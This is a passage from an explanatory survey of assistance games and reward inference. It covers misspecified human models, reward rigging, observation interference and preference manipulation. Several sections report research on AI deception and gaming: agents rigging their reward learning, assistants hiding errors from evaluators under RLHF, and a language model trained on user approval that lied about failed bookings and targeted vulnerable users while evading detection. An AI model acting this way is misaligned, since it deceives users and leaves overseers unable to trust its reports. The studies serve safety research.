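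A rational coffee drinker and an anti-rational tea drinker, who always picks what they like least, choose the same thing from every menu, so an assistant can't tell them apart by offering new choices. This ambiguity is worse than the one between liking the taste of coffee and needing the caffeine, which an assistant could resolve by offering decaf. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that acting cautiously can't protect an assistant that makes no assumptions about how the person turns preferences into choices. Whatever policy it follows, its regret is at least half the largest possible under some reward function that fits the evidence.

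Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together, and argue that this preference favours the wrong explanations:

1. Any pair that fits can generate the person's policy, so its program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself.
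2. The three explanations in the table need only the policy and a few extra lines of code, so they are close to the minimum length.
3. Reversing the signs of both the true planner and the true reward function also takes only a few lines, so the exact opposite of the truth is about as simple as the truth.
4. The true explanation is probably much longer than the minimum, because it has to describe people's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

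The first three steps hold for any programming language that can express these operations briefly. The fourth is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it partly by pointing out that people disagree, and sometimes change their minds, about what counts as rational.

The assistant therefore needs what they call normative assumptions about what people want, or what counts as a mistake, which it cannot learn from observation. Assuming that people choose better options more often than worse ones rules out the second row of the table. Another useful assumption might be that regret usually signals a mistake. If a person eats crisps every night and complains about it every morning, an assistant with this assumption could infer that they would rather not eat the crisps. Without it, the assistant could equally conclude that they enjoy complaining. People often agree about when someone else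 is being irrational, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions of this kind.

### Which errors an inference method tolerates

Few people would object to assuming that behaviour is better than random. But an assistant needs a much more exact model than that, and the model will be wrong in some respects. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors are harmless. In their framework, a person with true reward function R behaves according to a rule g, while the assistant assumes a rule f. Given unlimited data, the assistant settles on some reward function R′ for which

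f(R′) = g(R)

The assistant tolerates the error if R′ is always close enough to R. Skalse and Abate use two standards of closeness. The weaker requires R′ and R to have the same optimal policies, and the stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

| What the assistant assumes | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| The person always acts optimally | None | None |
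| The person is Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes | Only a wrong β |
| The person trades reward against keeping their choices random (maximum causal entropy) | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

To see the difference between the two standards, take a person who likes coffee best, then tea, then water, but keeps the tea on a high shelf. They choose coffee 50% of the time, water 30% and tea 20%. A Boltzmann-rational model that leaves out the shelf implies that they prefer water to tea. The assistant still correctly makes coffee, but on a day without coffee it serves water, the person's least favourite drink.

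A wrong β only stretches or shrinks the inferred differences in value. If the true β is 2.8 and the assistant assumes 1.4, it infers differences twice as large as the real ones but keeps them in the right order. The error can still matter when the assistant compares those differences with a fixed penalty for asking a question.

Errors about how the person discounts future rewards are more serious. Skalse and Abate prove that standard models cannot guarantee the right optimal policies unless the assistant has exactly the right discount factor. In 2023 they expected a nearly correct discount factor to give a nearly correct reward function, but in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) they proved that it does not always do so.

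For example, suppose an activity brings a person no reward today or tomorrow, and they are indifferent to it. Their discount factor is 0.9, but the assistant assumes 0.91. The assistant can explain the indifference with a reward of 0 on both days, or with 1,000 today and −1,099 tomorrow, because 1,000 − 0.91 × 1,099 is about 0. But with the person's real discount factor, the second explanation makes the activity worth 1,000 − 0.9 × 1,099, or about 11. The same error can occur if the assistant assumes 0.901, since rewards of 10,000 today and −11,099 tomorrow come to about 0 with that discount factor and about 11 with the real one.

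Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies identically, to 1. They prove that any error in the discount factor, however small, can produce a distance of at least 0.5, which they describe as very large. Errors about how actions change the world can do the same. A bet that wins 1,000 on heads and loses 1,000 on tails has an expected value of 0 with a fair coin and 20 if heads comes up 51% of the time.

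Small errors in the observed behaviour can also have large effects. With β = 1.4, a person who values coffee 0.01 points above tea chooses coffee 50.35% of the time, and one with the opposite preference chooses it 49.65%. Misjudging the frequency by less than one percentage point can therefore reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate prove that every model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward has this weakness, including the Boltzmann-rational one.

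These are worst cases, and a large distance does not always mean a large loss. In the last example, serving the wrong drink loses the person only 0.01 points. However, people may also choose almost at random when a decision is important but hard to understand, and then a strong preference can produce only a weak signal.

### When better models do give better rewards

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They also find that a tiny error in the model can lead to a huge error in θ, but their proof alters the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the dataset, which is unlikely to happen by accident. Under an additional condition, they prove that

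average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × D

where D measures how far the person's real behaviour diverges from the model (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), averaged over the situations the person encounters. Halving D halves the bound. If c is 0.5 and D is 0.01, for example, the average squared error is at most 0.04, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.2.

The condition, strong log-concavity, requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards as θ changes, by an amount set by c. Roughly, if an action becomes less likely as a reward rises, it cannot become more likely again as the reward rises further. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla would not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates the condition, but many natural biases satisfied it in their experiments.

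Hong and colleagues tested this with simulated people who were short-sighted or overestimated their control over events, and with recordings of ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A model based on near-optimal play therefore gave wrong estimates of where they were trying to land. As the researchers made the model more like the players' real behaviour, the error in the estimate of θ shrank steadily.

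Skalse and Abate object that this work measures error by the distance between parameters, and two reward functions can be close by that measure while ranking policies in opposite orders. They also object that it assumes the data determine a single best θ, which is seldom true. Both objections matter less when θ is simple. In Lunar Lander, θ was one number, the position of the pad, so it could not represent a reward of 1,000 today and −1,099 tomorrow. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards could avoid some of their negative results, provided that the true reward is still one of those allowed.

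In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly treating people as Boltzmann-rational harmed inference about their preferences far more than the irrationality itself did. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a nearby reward because they cannot see a better one further away. An assistant that assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational will wrongly infer that the far reward cannot be much better to them, when they would happily have walked to it if they had seen it.

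The assistant can also be wrong about what the person could have chosen. If a shop has sold out of everything except peanuts, a customer who buys peanuts reveals little about their tastes, but an assistant that thinks the shelves were full will conclude that they like peanuts best. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) shows that, in the most extreme case, the person's choice looks like the worst possible one under their true reward, so the assistant moves strongly towards the opposite reward. Other errors about the options do much less harm, so a designer who is unsure what the options were may be able to choose a safer assumption.

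### When the true reward is missing from Θ

Restricting Θ, the set of reward parameters the assistant considers, makes inference more stable but may exclude the true parameters. If it does, more data can make the assistant confident in the wrong ones.

Suppose a person wants coffee in the morning and tea in the evening, and has six of every ten drinks in the morning. The assistant's Θ contains only "coffee" and "tea", without the time of day, and the assistant starts with 50% on each. Under the four-in-five model from the start of this report, each coffee multiplies the odds of "coffee" by 4 and each tea divides them by 4.

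| Drinks observed | Coffees and teas | Odds of "coffee" | Probability of "coffee" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 and 4 | 16 to 1 | 94.1% |
| 20 | 12 and 8 | 256 to 1 | 99.6% |
| 100 | 60 and 40 | About a trillion to 1 | Almost 100% |

Both descriptions are wrong, but the assistant becomes sure of "coffee" because that description is less bad. With the payoffs from the earlier tea and coffee example, it should ask only while its confidence is below 95%, so after 20 drinks it stops asking and serves coffee every evening.

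Checking the model's predictions would catch this particular error. A coffee drinker who errs one time in five should choose tea about 20 times in 100, and 40 teas would be five standard deviations above that. But if the assistant also estimates how reliable the person is, the check no longer works, because the 40 teas perfectly fit a person who prefers coffee and picks the wrong drink 40% of the time. After 100 drinks the assistant is still 99.97% sure of "coffee", and it now also believes that the person's judgement is poor. By the reasoning of the off-switch game, it then has little reason to defer when they ask for tea.

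A designer could fix this case by adding the time of day to Θ, but someone has to think of it first. A set that is adequate today can also become inadequate as the world changes. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) gives the example of an AI trained to value transparency, in the sense of explaining its reasoning clearly. The system may later become able to write clear, convincing explanations that do not reflect how it reached its answer, and the original specification does not distinguish these from faithful ones.

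### People who are still learning what they like

So far the person has always known θ, even when acting on it badly. Chan and colleagues study what happens when the person has to discover their preferences by trying things. Their model, the assistive multi-armed bandit, takes its name from a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. In terms of drinks, each round works as follows:

1. The person asks for a drink, based on how much they enjoyed earlier ones.
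2. The assistant serves that drink or a different one.
3. The person finds out whether they like it. The assistant sees only what the person asks for next.

If the person already knew what they liked and asked for it more often than anything else, the assistant could serve the most requested drink and make only a limited number of mistakes, however long the game lasted. Helping someone who is still learning what they like is harder. Suppose the person knows that tea is good half the time but doesn't know that coffee is good 80% of the time. They try coffee once, dislike it, and ask for tea from then on. An assistant that takes requests as evidence of settled preferences serves tea forever, losing an average of 0.3 per round compared with serving coffee. An assistant that accounts for the person's learning would bring them coffee a few more times.

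Chan and colleagues prove that such permanent mistakes can happen when the assistant ignores the person's learning. They also prove that the assistant can avoid these mistakes if the person most often asks for whatever has been best so far. It can serve every option occasionally, but less and less often, and otherwise serve the most requested one.

They then trained assistants for simulated people choosing among four options over 50 rounds. Always choosing the best option would earn a total reward of 40 on average. The table shows the change in total reward compared with no assistance.

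| How the person learns | Assistant trained for this way of learning | Assistant assumes the person already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best option so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats an option after a good result, switches after a bad one | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option with the probability that it is best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might turn out to be good | +2.43 | +1.28 |
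| Plans experiments almost optimally | −0.71 | −1.50 |

For four of the five kinds of learner, an assistant that ignored the person's learning was worse than no assistant. One likely reason is that it treats an experiment as a mistake and replaces the new option with the old favourite. It also draws conclusions too quickly. For three of these kinds of learner, inference that ignored learning gave the true reward parameter a lower probability density after five choices than the prior had.

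People who learn well on their own are not necessarily the easiest to help. Someone who switches after every bad result keeps abandoning good options, however long they play. But their next request always reveals whether they liked the last drink, so a perfect assistant could learn as quickly as if it had tasted the drinks itself. With the trained assistant, this person's regret was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the near-optimal planner working alone. The planner's requests reveal less, and the planner's regret rose to about 3.9 with an assistant. A perfect assistant would have avoided that increase by following the planner's requests. Across twelve learning strategies, those that revealed more about the best option tended to have lower regret with assistance (correlation −0.82).

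The experiments show that modelling how a person learns can matter, but they don't show how to do it for real people. Chan and colleagues trained each assistant against a learning strategy they had written themselves, and the options' payoffs never depended on what had happened before. A designer would first have to find out how users learn, which is difficult. A rough model may still be useful, since the assistant trained for people who usually pick the option that has done best so far also helped the other three kinds of imperfect learner.

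### People without a complete ranking

All these models assume that the person has a complete ranking of the options, meaning that for any two, the person either prefers one or values them equally. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) argues that people often weigh several goals that have no fixed exchange rate, and that forcing them to choose makes them look irrational.

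Suppose someone wants rest and culture from a holiday. A beach trip scores 8 for rest and 2 for culture, while a city trip scores 2 for rest and 8 for culture. Benavoli and colleagues assume that a person who has to choose settles on a weight for each goal at that moment, and that the weights vary between occasions. If the weights average one half, the person picks each trip half the time, and an assistant might conclude that the person is indifferent between the two.

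If the beach trip is improved by 0.5 on both scores, an indifferent person would always choose it over the city. But if the weight on rest has a standard deviation of 0.1, this person chooses it over the city only 66% of the time. They would still always choose it over the original beach trip, because it is better in both respects. At the average weights, the improved trip is 0.5 better than either alternative, so a Boltzmann-rational model with a single reward function predicts that the person will choose it equally often in both comparisons, and cannot fit both 66% and 100%.

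The error also affects whether the assistant defers. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if forced choices have made a person look unreliable, an assistant that is certain of the person's average trade-off would never find it best to defer to them. They propose letting people answer that two options are incomparable, and having the assistant learn a separate utility function for each goal. If the person is rational, no other option is then better on every goal than deferring.

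This guarantee is weaker than the original one because other options may be equally defensible. Suppose an action is better for rest but worse for culture than doing nothing. Acting at once is then not worse on every goal either, so the ranking gives the assistant no reason to wait for the person. A designer who wants it to wait has to add a rule for such cases.

Spizzirri takes this point further, using the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. A content moderator, for example, has to balance free expression, safety, accuracy and cultural sensitivity. A system can list the options that no other option beats on every value, but it must eventually pick one. Spizzirri argues that it then has to use hidden weights, choose arbitrarily, or ask a human every time. Assistance games have the same problem because θ ranges over possible utility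 functions, so the assistant can be unsure which utility function the person has but must assume that they have one.

If the person really has no ranking between the beach and the city, the assistant can choose arbitrarily, and either trip will serve them. But a series of such choices can leave them worse off. An assistant might swap the improved beach trip for the city trip, and later swap the city trip for the original beach trip. The person cannot rank the two options in either swap, yet they end up with a trip that is worse for both rest and culture than the one they started with. An assistant can avoid this by remembering what it has given up and refusing to end with anything worse. It doesn't need to decide how to weigh rest against culture to do so.

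Benavoli and colleagues note that *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) questions the more basic assumption that an AI should maximise human preferences. If that assumption is wrong, a richer description of preferences would not be enough.

### Several people with conflicting aims

An assistant serving more than one person may face conflicting rankings even if each person's own ranking is complete. If three housemates rank drinks coffee–tea–juice, tea–juice–coffee and juice–coffee–tea, two prefer coffee to tea, two prefer tea to juice, and two prefer juice to coffee, so no reward function can reproduce all three majority preferences.

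Adding up everyone's rewards avoids such cycles but requires a common scale, which behaviour does not supply. Ana prefers a warm room to a cool one by 1 point on such a scale, and Ben prefers a cool room by 1.5, so the total favours a cool room. But Ana chooses very consistently, with a β of 2.8, while Ben's is 1.4. An assistant that assumes 1.4 for both infers that Ana's preference is worth 2 points and heats the room. A wrong β left the ranking intact for one person, but with two people it can change which option the assistant chooses.

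Even with a perfect estimate of β, someone still has to decide whether a point for Ana should count the same as a point for Ben. Spizzirri similarly objects that when language models are trained on ratings from people with different values, averages and majority votes can hide the minority's view. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that reward learning does not specify whose reward to learn or how to combine different people's values.

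### Reward functions as useful approximations

A reward function can be useful without fully describing what someone values, such as when an assistant only has to choose between coffee and tea. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that inferring preferences from choices, as economists do, is often an acceptable approximation. Spizzirri thinks fixed specifications are often adequate for tools that do a limited task under outside supervision, and mainly criticizes their use in autonomous systems that change the conditions under which people wrote them.

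A simple bound supports this defence. If the estimated reward for every option is within e of the true reward, then the option that looks best is at most 2e worse than the best option. For a task with many rounds and a discount factor γ, the loss is at most 2e / (1 − γ), or 20e when γ is 0.9. A small error in the reward therefore causes only a limited loss, even if the approximation gets many close comparisons wrong.

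The bound holds only if the estimate is accurate for every option the assistant might take, including ones the person has never tried. The person's ordinary behaviour is weak evidence about untried options, and a powerful assistant has more of these. The proxy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's content recommender failed in this way.

Skalse and Abate recommend examining a learned reward function before relying on it, combining behaviour with other evidence, and using planning methods that allow for errors in the reward. A designer could apply the first suggestion to the coffee drinker in this section by checking the assistant's predictions separately for mornings and evenings. This would show that the person chose all the teas that looked like random mistakes in the evening.

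## When the assistant can change the evidence or the preferences

An assistant with a wrong model of a person can do more harm if it can also influence what the person does. If it puts the tea on a high shelf, it will see the person choose coffee more often, and if it ignores the shelf's effect on those choices, it will conclude that the person prefers coffee. If coffee is also easier to make well, the assistant has a reason to move the tea.

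### Rigging what gets learned

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while trying to maximise it. In its main example, a child who is unsure whether to become a banker or a doctor asks one parent and treats the answer as settling which reward function is right. The banker's reward function is easier to satisfy, so the child gets a reward of 10 under it, compared with 1 under the doctor's.

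In this framework, a learning process is a rule that assigns a probability to each reward function after any history of actions and observations. The child's rule is always the same, but how well it works depends on what the parents would say.

| What the parents would say | What the child controls by choosing whom to ask | Type of learning process |
|---|---|---|
| They always agree, on either career with equal probability | Nothing | Uninfluenceable |
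| Each independently names either career with equal probability | The outcome when they disagree, but not the overall odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother says "banker" and the father says "doctor" | The career itself | Riggable |

A process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, and the agent's actions affect only how much it finds out about those facts. In symbols, there must be fixed probabilities P(R | μ) for which

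P(R | history) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | history)

where the sum runs over the possible environments μ. A process is unriggable if the reward function the agent can expect to end up with, averaged over everything it might observe, is the same whatever policy it follows. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, but the reverse does not always hold.

In the riggable case, the child asks the mother, earns 10 and has learned nothing. Suppose asking the mother also loses a point under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because that earns 9 and asking the father earns 1, although asking the father would have scored higher under either reward function alone. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any riggable process can lead to a guaranteed loss of this kind under a suitable relabelling of its reward functions.

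Unriggable processes can go wrong too. Suppose a coin toss determines whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is meant to try to win. Before the toss, it can press a switch to be rewarded for losing instead. Either way, it has an even chance of being rewarded for a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent presses the switch.

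Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a small grid with money on one side, a stethoscope on the other and a parent at each end. An agent lost 0.1 points per step. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent took the money without asking either. Until it asked, its rule gave each career a probability of one half, so it counted its reward as 4.9 points, when the correct reward function gave −0.1.

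Armstrong and colleagues propose basing the reward on something the agent can't affect. Suppose an agent is told to maximise whatever reward function is in an envelope an hour from now. It can write its own function and put that in the envelope. If the instruction refers instead to what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, tampering gains it nothing. This works for any learning process, but the designers have to settle the details in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so a designer who wants to be able to correct the process later has to give up some of this protection.

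### Whether an assistance game can be rigged

An assistance game with a correct model of the person is uninfluenceable, because θ is settled before play begins and the assistant's actions cannot alter it. Suppose the assistant takes action a and then observes y. Its average belief afterwards is

Σ P(y | a) × b_y(θ) = Σ b(θ) × P(y | a, θ) = b(θ)

where both sums run over the possible observations. The assistant can choose an action that will teach it more or less, but it can't expect any action to move its belief in a particular direction. It also has no reason to avoid a free answer, as the agent on the grid did, because the value of information to a single decision-maker is never negative.

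This result holds only if the assistant uses the same probabilities to predict what the person will do and to interpret what they did. Suppose coffee is worth 10 to a coffee drinker, tea 5 to a tea drinker, and the wrong drink 0 to either. The person is equally likely to be either type. With both drinks within reach, people choose the one they prefer four times out of five, but if the assistant hides the tea, everyone takes coffee. The assistant then makes the next drink.

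| Where the tea is | Expected reward with a correct model | Expected reward if every choice counts as free | Actual average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within reach | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Hidden | 5 | 8 | 5 |

The correct assistant predicts that everyone will take coffee when the tea is hidden, so its belief stays at 50% and it leaves the tea where it is. The faulty one makes the same prediction but then treats each cup as a free choice and becomes 80% sure of "coffee". It hides the tea because it expects to gain 2 points, but it loses 1.

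An assistant that also wrongly used the four-in-five model for prediction would have no reason to hide the tea, because it would not foresee the effect. However, an assistant could plausibly predict people well and still misinterpret their behaviour. It can learn to predict people from data, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that its designers have to supply the assumptions that link behaviour to preferences.

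This is also the main point of disagreement about rigging. *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* quotes Rohin Shah's argument that an assistance game contains a true, unknown reward function by construction, but replies that the problem remains because someone still has to work out what human preferences are and put the key assumptions into the machine. *Learning and manipulating learning*, an introduction to the 2020 paper, likewise warns that an agent that starts with a prior and updates it on evidence may still be able to manipulate the process. Shah is right about the game as defined, but the warnings apply to an assistant whose updating rule does not match how people behave.

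### Hiding information from the person

Even an assistant with the right model and the right goal may affect what the person sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies games in which each player may see things the other does not. An action interferes with observations if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the reward but given the person more information.

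The best assistant often reveals more than it has to. In one example, an assistant installs software on a remote machine, and the installation works half the time. The person can run an experiment, worth 1 if the software works and −2 if it does not, or do nothing. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the person does nothing. If the assistant turns logging on first, the person runs the experiment only when the installation has worked, and gets 0.5 on average. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant with no private information never needs to interfere when the person plays optimally.

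They identify three reasons why an assistant might interfere for the person's benefit:

- The assistant may know something it cannot say. Suppose a person is choosing from a list of four software versions, and only the assistant knows which one is compatible with their system. A person who picks at random succeeds a quarter of the time. If the assistant removes the other three from the list, they always succeed.
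- The assistant may want to learn what the person prefers. A person has to choose between two computers that both specialise in ordinary processing, so their choice reveals nothing about whether they would rather have one built for graphics. If the assistant makes one of the two look like a graphics machine, it learns this and can use it in later decisions.
- The person may decide better with less information. One of two settings is worth 0 and the other is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability. A short summary identifies the better setting, while the full manual also gives its value. For a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1, the summary leads to an average of 3.93 and the manual to 3.86, because the person makes many more mistakes when they know that only 1 point is at stake.

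Communication removes the first two reasons. An assistant that can tell the person which version is compatible doesn't need to shorten the list, and a person who can state their preferences doesn't have to reveal them through a misleading choice. The theorem assumes that messages are free and that both sides understand them. Communication does not help with the third reason, which comes from how the person handles information.

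What the person knows about the assistant also affects whether the shortened list hides anything. If they know that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, they learn more about compatibility from the short list than they would from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that when interference is defined to take the assistant's whole policy into account, some optimal pair of policies always avoids it. But that pair may require the person to use an elaborate code, such as choosing the first computer to mean "I like graphics machines".

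Their experiment measures how much hiding products raises or lowers the person's payoff. Each of five products has two scores, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and is worth their sum. The person sees only the first score, and the assistant may see some of the second scores. The assistant can hide products, but it cannot see the first scores, so it may hide one the person would have been right to choose. The table gives the average payoff for a person who always picks the visible product with the highest first score.

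| Products hidden | Assistant sees no second scores | Assistant sees all five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

An assistant that knows nothing extra should hide nothing, while one that sees all the second scores should hide two or three products. Emmons and colleagues also simulated less reliable people, with an assistant that saw two of the second scores. When people chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, which meant it made the choice itself. By this measure, an assistant that considers someone's judgement poor has a reason to secretly make decisions for them. Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants could tell people when they hide something and let them override it.

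### Feedback from people who see only part of the work

The assistant that turned logging on received the person's true reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead rewards a model according to people's judgements of the results. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that if those people see only part of what happened, standard RLHF favours the policy that looks best to them, whether or not it is best.

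They also use software installation as an example. Suppose installation succeeds half the time and success is worth 6. A failure with a visible error is worth −2, and one with a hidden error is worth −4 because it is harder to repair. Installing with errors visible is therefore worth 2 on average, and installing with errors hidden is worth 1. Skipping the installation is worth 0. The log is empty both when the installation is skipped and when it fails with a hidden error.

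Now suppose that when the log is empty, the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the assistant skipped the installation. The evaluator then values an empty log at 0.1 × −4 = −0.4. Hiding errors gets an average rating of 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × −0.4 = 2.8, more than the 2 for installing openly, so training teaches the assistant to hide them. If the evaluator put the chance of a hidden failure above 50%, installing openly would get the higher rating.

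Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The policy scores higher with the evaluator and makes them overestimate its results more. An evaluator who is too suspicious causes the opposite problem, overjustification, in which the assistant gives up real reward to prove that it did the work. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends the weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps. They prove that if what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, a policy that is optimal under RLHF but not truly optimal must show at least one of these faults.

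A training method can do better if it is given the evaluator's beliefs after each observation. In four small simulated tests, standard RLHF always chose the wrong action, while a method that used these beliefs chose the right one in three. The adjusted method can fail because some outcomes look identical to the evaluator. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so feedback can never show how much the person values each of those outcomes. The researchers also knew exactly what the simulated evaluators believed, and finding out what real people believe is much harder.

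### When the preferences themselves change

In all the cases so far, the person has a fixed θ, and at worst the assistant is wrong about it. But people's preferences change, and an assistant can change them. Changing preferences differ from fixed tastes that a person gradually discovers, because there may be no single θ to discover.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this by letting θ change from one round to the next. The transition probabilities become

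T(next s, next θ | s, θ, a)

so the assistant's action can affect both the world and the person's reward function. Here θ covers anything that affects how the person judges an outcome, including beliefs and emotions. The same event can be good according to one θ and bad according to another, so the designer has to decide whose judgement counts.

In their main example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first Bob would rate seeing one at −100. Once he has seen one, he becomes a believer and rates each further one at +100. If the assistant stops, he returns to his original views. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0 and the assistant acts for five days.

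| Whose preferences count | Value of always showing conspiracy theories | What the objective permits | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −500 | Holding him to his first preferences after he has changed his mind | Changes he would reject at the start, even if he would later be grateful |
| Bob's on each day | 300 | Changes whose later gains outweigh the early losses | Changes that take too long to pay off |
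| Bob's at the end | 500 | Any change he will approve of afterwards | Changes he will regret at the end |

Counting only Bob's initial preferences protects him here, but it would also keep him a believer if he had started as one. This rule can also give the assistant a reason to change someone's preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however unhappy he becomes.

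Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods implicitly determine which of a person's changing preferences count. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time count the user's preferences at each moment. Reward learning can amount to counting the initial preferences. RLHF resembles counting the final ones, because people judge a response after it has affected them.

Planning over a shorter period helps in some cases. An assistant that counts Bob's daily preferences gains by converting him only if it plans at least three days ahead, since converting him loses 100 on the first day and the second day only recovers that loss. But clickbait gets clicks immediately and loses the user's trust later, so a system that plans one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not.

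Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and none avoids both bad influence and excessive caution. The strictest allows only policies that every possible version of the person considers at least as good as having no assistant. In Bob's case, the only such policy is to do nothing. We also can't tell from the mathematics whether the influence is bad, because the same numbers could describe someone who hates their first run and then comes to love running, and many people would want an assistant to encourage that.

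*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting the amount of influence instead of forbidding it. Its rule compares how a person's preferences would develop with the system and under a baseline policy, and caps both the total difference and the change in any one step. If designers can't observe preferences directly, they can compare choices. Suppose a person would choose a long article over a short video 60% of the time under the baseline. With a cap of 10 percentage points, the system must keep that rate between 50% and 70%. The cap limits the damage without requiring the designer to decide which changes are good, though someone still has to choose the baseline and the size of the cap.

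### Models trained on users' approval

An assistant in an assistance game treats a thumbs-up as evidence of what the person wants. If developers instead use the thumbs-up as the reward, training reinforces any behavior that gets one. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests how this affects language models.

They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and repeatedly trained it on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. It learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds of training in four kinds of conversation:

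- In therapy-style chats, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs, steal or use violence.
- When a booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the risks.
- On political questions, it agreed strongly with users' views, however extreme.

In the therapy chats, the researchers then made only some users willing to reward harmful advice, and gave those users background details suggesting that they were easily led. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while advising everyone else appropriately.

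Targeting even such a small group raises the average rating. Suppose the vulnerable 2% rate harmful encouragement at +1 and good advice at −1, and everyone else does the reverse. Giving everyone good advice averages 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, and giving everyone harmful encouragement averages −0.96. A model that can tell the groups apart and gives each the response it prefers averages 1. The gain from targeting shrinks as the vulnerable group gets smaller, but it stays positive.

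This selectivity also makes the behaviour hard to detect. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved scores on those tests but did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, however, the trained model stopped lying about successful bookings and learned to steer users away from booking, which was harder for the second model to detect.

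The same pattern appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. But Williams and colleagues chose settings in which they expected problems and wrote the instructions for the simulated users, so the results do not show how often this happens with real users. Most of the bad behaviour exploited users' existing wishes or their ignorance of what had happened. They trained on conversations of only one or two exchanges, and when they tried up to ten, training was unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. The experiments are therefore better evidence that models learn to influence feedback than that they learn to change people's lasting preferences.

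More recent work finds large differences between models. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) measured how often 15 language models pushed users in tests of manipulation aimed at vulnerable people. Gemini 3 Flash's rate ranged from 16.1% to 95.3% across five test conditions, while GPT-6.1 Sol's never exceeded 2.1%. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 mini, reached 80.2% and 41.1%. High rates are therefore avoidable, but the same model's rate can vary widely between conditions, so a low rate in one test is weak evidence of a low rate in another.

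An assistant's effects on people can outlast the conversation. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that appeals to authority and emotion changed behaviour most, and that some effects were still present a week later. People recovered less after repeated exposure. The study measured compliance, trust and behaviour, which can change even when a person's preferences do not. But an assistant that learns from behaviour would count a week of altered choices as evidence about θ, including the choices it had caused.

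## Joint inference and action in language-model assistants

The chatbots in the previous section learned to win users' approval because approval was their reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the main way of turning a language model into an assistant, also rewards approval, though usually from raters instead of the user. RLHF is a form of reward learning, which separates learning the reward from acting on it. Assistance games try to join these two stages.

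### How human-feedback training works

*From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, describes the usual steps:

1. A language model that has only learned to predict text learns to follow instructions by imitating example replies. This is supervised fine-tuning.
2. Raters compare alternative replies to the same message and rank them.
3. A second model, the reward model, learns from thousands of these rankings to give each reply a score, r.
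4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that high-scoring replies become more likely, with a limit on how far it can drift from where it started.

The third step usually assumes that

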